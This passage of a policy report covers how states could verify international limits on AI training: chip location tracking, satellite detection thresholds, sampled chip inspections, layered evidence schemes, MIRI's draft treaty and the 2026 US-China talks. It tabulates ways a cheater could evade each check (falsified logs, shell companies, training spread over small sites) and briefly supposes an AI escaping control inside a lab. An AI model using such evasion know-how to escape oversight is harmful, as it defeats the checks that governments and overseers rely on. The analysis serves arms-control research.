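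The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. The early tests make it hard to argue that the basic idea is infeasible, but nobody has shown how well tracking would withstand a government trying to defeat it.

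China's objection to chip tracking is about control of the chips. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a built-in way to disable chips would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. He distinguished such hardware controls from optional software that the customer manages.

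Supporters of tracking can reply that a location check doesn't require a kill switch. The chip only has to sign a number, which reveals nothing about the customer's data to the landmark. This answers Reber's main worry well but does less to reassure the Chinese government. A map of China's chips would be valuable to the American government, and Chinese users would have to trust software that an American company could update. It might help if both sides inspected the code together and both ran landmarks, which would be closer to Karnofsky's idea of rivals giving each other access.

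### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI has built the most detailed public map of large AI data centers. Its researchers find candidates in news reports, company announcements, social media and older databases. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the area, found freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

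According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Construction permits can show the owner, the planned buildings and the capacity of the generators. Epoch AI then counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit implied.

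To estimate computing capacity from power, analysts divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. The result depends heavily on the type of chip. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest by computing power, has about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An analyst who assumed the wrong chips could get the capacity wrong by a factor of more than two.

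Epoch's map covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). Koopmanschap and Barten apply an older percentage, 15%, to a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalent chips. The 15% dates from November 2025, when Epoch had mapped 13 American sites and put the world total at roughly 15 million. The increase since then is impressive, but Epoch looks mostly for large sites, whose owners usually aren't trying to hide them.

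The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, tested what satellite images can add to companies' accounts. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permission for 15.

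FAS found images much more useful for checking a known site than for discovering a new one. They also show construction better than later activity, because a finished data center looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a dangerous model or sitting idle. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to plan and build, so a monitor may have a long time to notice a new one, but it would get no such warning of a small project that moves into an existing building.

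### How small a site could escape notice

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look ordinary. The training times in this table assume that each chip reaches 40% of 10^15 FLOP per second:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
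|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those at hospitals and hotels | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-meter container | About 8 years |

A site near the detection limit could thus cross the EU's reporting threshold in a month and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in about 290 days. Epoch defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's speed with 8-bit numbers, which is almost twice the speed assumed here. A developer training with 8-bit numbers at the same 40% efficiency would need about half the time.

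The 10 MW limit comes from a single test of a computer program that identifies data centers in images. The program recognized every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it. But a search of a whole country would also turn up many factories and other buildings that look similar. Electricity records are ambiguous too, since a steady load of 10 MW could belong to a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

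Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also try to use sales data to set an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch had matched 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could account for much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unmatched.

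This limit is weaker than it sounds, because Epoch's researchers estimate how many chips each company bought, mainly from financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and don't trace individual chips to a building. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that chips a cloud company rents out still count as the cloud company's. The customer using them can therefore be secret even when the owner is known. A million hidden chips would also be enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days, if they worked together at the speed assumed in the table.

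A developer might not need to put the chips in one place. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could together reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster, or in 58 days if slow connections halved their speed. Each site would use only about 1 MW, well below the satellite limit. As Seferis and Fist noted, nobody knows yet whether this would work for the largest training runs.

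A monitor would be more likely to notice such a project if it kept a total of the chips missing from any location and considered that a few thousand missing from several places might be in a single cluster. Ten thousand H100-equivalents is only about 1.5% of Epoch's central estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

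## Checking an agreement between rival states, up to the talks of 2026

A monitor that has found a data center and counted its chips still has to work out what the chips have been computing. That is much harder if the owner is a government that has signed an agreement to limit AI training and is secretly breaking it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method that many later designs have drawn on. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google's DeepMind laboratory trained in 2022.)

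### Inspecting a sample of chips

In Shavit's scheme, the chips keep records and inspectors check a few of them:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It also stores a hash, a short string calculated from the copy. Different weights would almost certainly give a different hash.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and saved versions of the model from different stages.
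3. An inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the hashes.
4. The developer shows which training run produced each hash. The two sides then check that the transcript really leads to those weights, ideally without revealing the data to the inspector.

An inspector needs only one chip from an illegal run. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model for 10^25 FLOP beyond the legal limit and takes a month over it. At full speed, this would occupy about 3,900 chips. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of them will hold at least one by the end of the month. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.7% chance of holding the evidence, and n inspections will find it with probability:

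1 − (1 − 0.037)^n

This reaches 90% at 62 inspections. Smaller runs take far more inspections to catch. Shavit calculated that the same company would face about 24,300 a year for a run the size of the one behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

Shavit estimated that catching training runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips per year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That equals 30 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's world total, but at recent growth rates the world total will soon exceed Shavit's assumption.

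The estimate also assumes inspectors have a complete list of chips. Many older chips lack the security features the scheme needs. Shavit knew of no reliable way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so owners would have to keep some chips outside the scheme.

### Ten ways to catch a cheater

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting forbidden training runs or data centers, grouped by whose help a monitor needs. A state can use national technical means without the suspected country's permission. Inspectors need that country to let them in, and the hardware methods need chipmakers to cooperate.

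| Group | Method | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Satellite and aerial images | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake |
| | Whistleblowers | Keep the project small and secret |
| | Energy monitoring | Put the data center in a power plant |
| | Customs records | Make chips at home or use old ones |
| | Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
| Access needed | Data center inspections | Hide hardware or falsify logs |
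| | Chip factory inspections | Hide a production line |
| | Inspections of AI developers | Move the work to an organization not registered as a developer |
| Special hardware needed | Chip location tracking | Fake the location |
| | Chips that report forbidden uses | Alter the chip's built-in software, or spread out the training |

Most of these methods have precedents. New START, a nuclear treaty that took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia to carry out up to 18 inspections each per year. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country must accept it.

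These rights have proved fragile. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no country has ever demanded a short-notice inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

Whistleblowing has a stronger record, at least against companies. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million from American regulators. Someone who exposes a secret government program takes a much greater risk, and Scher suggests offering asylum to both the whistleblower and their family.

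### Combining the methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on declared uses of chips from the search for undeclared ones. For declared uses, a monitor has to confirm that the developer trained the model as it claims and that the model meets the agreed rules. The search has to cover unexplained activity in known data centers and data centers that nobody has declared. A cheater will exploit whichever check is weakest, so even excellent tests of declared models achieve little if nobody looks for hidden ones.

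Checking a known data center means accounting for how its chips' time was used. In an invented example, a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If the owner can prove what the chips were doing for 280,000 of those chip-days, 20,000 remain unexplained. With each chip running at 40% of its peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, that is enough for a training run of about 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

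Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence:

1. security features built into AI chips, which can log what the chips do;
2. network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange;
3. analog sensors such as power meters, combined with repeating some of the declared work on trusted computers;
4. whistleblower programs;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence agencies.

Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the others could still work if one failed. The last three could start with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the first three until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. For example, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a loose limit on undeclared computing. A government that can keep its staff loyal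 or frightened would weaken all of the last three layers at once.

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. The agreements they consider verifiable today mostly involve sharing or pooling knowledge, chips or other resources. They judge that nobody can yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They reach this conclusion under pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

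One version of their plan needs new monitoring devices in data center networks and a neutral data center that both sides build and guard. The devices record hashes of the data that passes between chips. Later, the developer encrypts the data and sends it to the neutral site. Computers there confirm that it matches the hashes, run the other side's secret tests on it and release only the results. An American inspector could learn whether a Chinese model had passed without seeing the model, and the developer wouldn't see the test.

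Separate devices have a political advantage over new features inside the chips, because both sides could make them together in an older, less secretive factory. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished leading chip without destroying it, so China could never be sure that an American chip had no hidden functions. Harack and colleagues think the devices might take as little as several months of focused work, but they concede that many questions about cost and large-scale use are open. The neutral data center is further away, since they say it still needs a realistic plan.

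Governments that need to verify an agreement quickly could rely more on human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspection can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately.

Inspectors with physical access could also enforce cruder limits without reading anybody's code. For example, they might let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. Text for users would fit through the connection, but the far larger updates that chips exchange during training would not. This seems more practical than waiting for perfect hardware, but suspicious governments would have to grant the access they will least want to give, especially at military sites.

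### A limit of sixteen chips

Scher and Thiergart wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction if developers continue as they are. A year later, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop, possibly for decades, progress toward AI that is far better than people at every mental task.

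| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Smaller training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Operating a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

The draft's upper limit on computation is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow.

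An owner would have to register any cluster of more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The sites that satellites can reliably find, at 10,000 chips, are about 600 times larger. At the 40% efficiency assumed above, a hidden site of 10,000 chips would reach the 10^24 limit in less than three days, and one with 1,000 chips would need 29 days. Even 16 chips, too few to require registration, could exceed the 10^23 limit on further training in about six months.

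Satellites alone therefore couldn't enforce the draft, and Scher and colleagues also rely on supply-chain tracking, intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers. The 16-chip limit could still be useful as a legal rule. If inspectors found 100 unregistered chips in a basement, they wouldn't have to prove what the chips had been computing, because the owner would already have broken the agreement.

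Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they do reporting thresholds. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after two years to give the same protection. The draft would therefore also ban some research.

### Research that needs few chips

A ban on research would be the hardest part to check. Scher cites an analysis of the new techniques behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these techniques with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, an amount that Scher calls "effectively undetectable". MIRI's draft also would not require such a small amount to be registered.

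But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers who want to advance the field eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to find. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Monitors could interview them or place permanent auditors in their companies, as the American nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978. AI systems could search a company's code for forbidden research and report only violations. Scher lists 28 mechanisms, some of which aren't ready to use.

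Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That would help with companies and academics, but much less with a government that breaks its own law.

Methods that depend on people will also become less useful as AI does more of the research. If a secret project needs 20 people instead of 2,000, fewer people might reveal it. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. But monitors could watch declared AI systems far more closely than most people would accept for human employees.

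### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks between the United States and China have dealt with simpler matters. President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Afterward, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

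China's foreign ministry said on May 19 that the Chinese and U.S. leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson talked about developing AI as well as governing it. Neither side mentioned inspections or limits on training in these statements.

Even so, the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The last round had taken place in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance.

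On July 28, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Such tools would let each country slow down without relying on trust alone. Karnofsky's Magma faced the same problem of trust with its competitors.

Before the September talks, the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20. The two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Xinhua's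 *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". By late September, the governments had also agreed to set up a communication channel and planned another round of talks for November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

A notification system could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it reveals only what a government knows and chooses to report. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet Union stayed silent until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Countries then negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Neighboring countries can check such reports by measuring radiation, but an AI system that escapes control inside a laboratory may leave no evidence abroad.

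Researchers from China and the West have begun to work on the missing checks together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. "We trained no model with more than 10^26 FLOP this year" is such a claim, while "we develop AI responsibly" is too vague. The researchers discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that all three need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. The paper doesn't bind either government, but it might give the negotiators a shared starting point.

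### Measuring the model instead of the chips

An agreement could also limit what models can do instead of how much computing goes into them. For instance, laboratories might agree on a series of ability levels and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards.

One possible yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of five means the model is, on average, about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones.

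A monitor could judge how close a project is to dangerous AI better from a good measure of ability than from a FLOP count. Perplexity is not good enough, because reinforcement learning can improve a model's abilities without improving its perplexity. Even a better measure would work only on models that developers hand over, and a cheating laboratory could submit a weaker model and keep its best one secret. A monitor would therefore still need the checks on chips and data centers.

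### How much doubt is acceptable

The main argument for starting now is that verification takes years to prepare, while AI is advancing quickly. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that time is the scarcest resource for keeping AI under control, and that the United States and China could create more of it together. Scher and colleagues add that delay lets more chips spread and gives governments more time to build secret facilities. Talks may also be useful before they produce any agreement. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that talks give the US government insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

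Cooperation has risks too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that sharing technical knowledge could help Chinese developers, and that a lead of even a few months might matter. It considers it safer to discuss nontechnical subjects, such as frameworks for managing risk.

Skeptics also doubt that Beijing would negotiate in good faith. A country that is behind can gain from talks that slow the leader while it catches up, and Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up America's lead. Large-scale chip smuggling into China adds to the doubt. A worse example is the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and, with no inspections under the convention, went on to run a huge secret weapons program.

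This is a strong argument against trusting promises, but a weaker one against an agreement with good checks, since the people who design such checks already assume that both sides may cheat. Beijing has its own reasons for suspicion, and Scher and colleagues expect each country to believe that the other is hiding chips. A small trial, such as mutual inspections of one civilian data center in each country, would cost little and show whether either government was willing to let inspectors in. The skeptics have a stronger case on small-scale research, where even willing governments couldn't prove much to each other.

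No monitoring system will remove all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can tolerate. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three. Scientists could estimate how many secret tests might go undetected with each number of inspections, but how many were acceptable depended on how much each government feared cheating compared with spying and a continued arms race.

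The two sides never agreed on a number. Instead, the treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests continued for decades.

An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by limiting the largest training runs but not smaller runs or research. It would need far fewer intrusive inspections than MIRI's draft, but it would protect people only while dangerous abilities required runs of that size.
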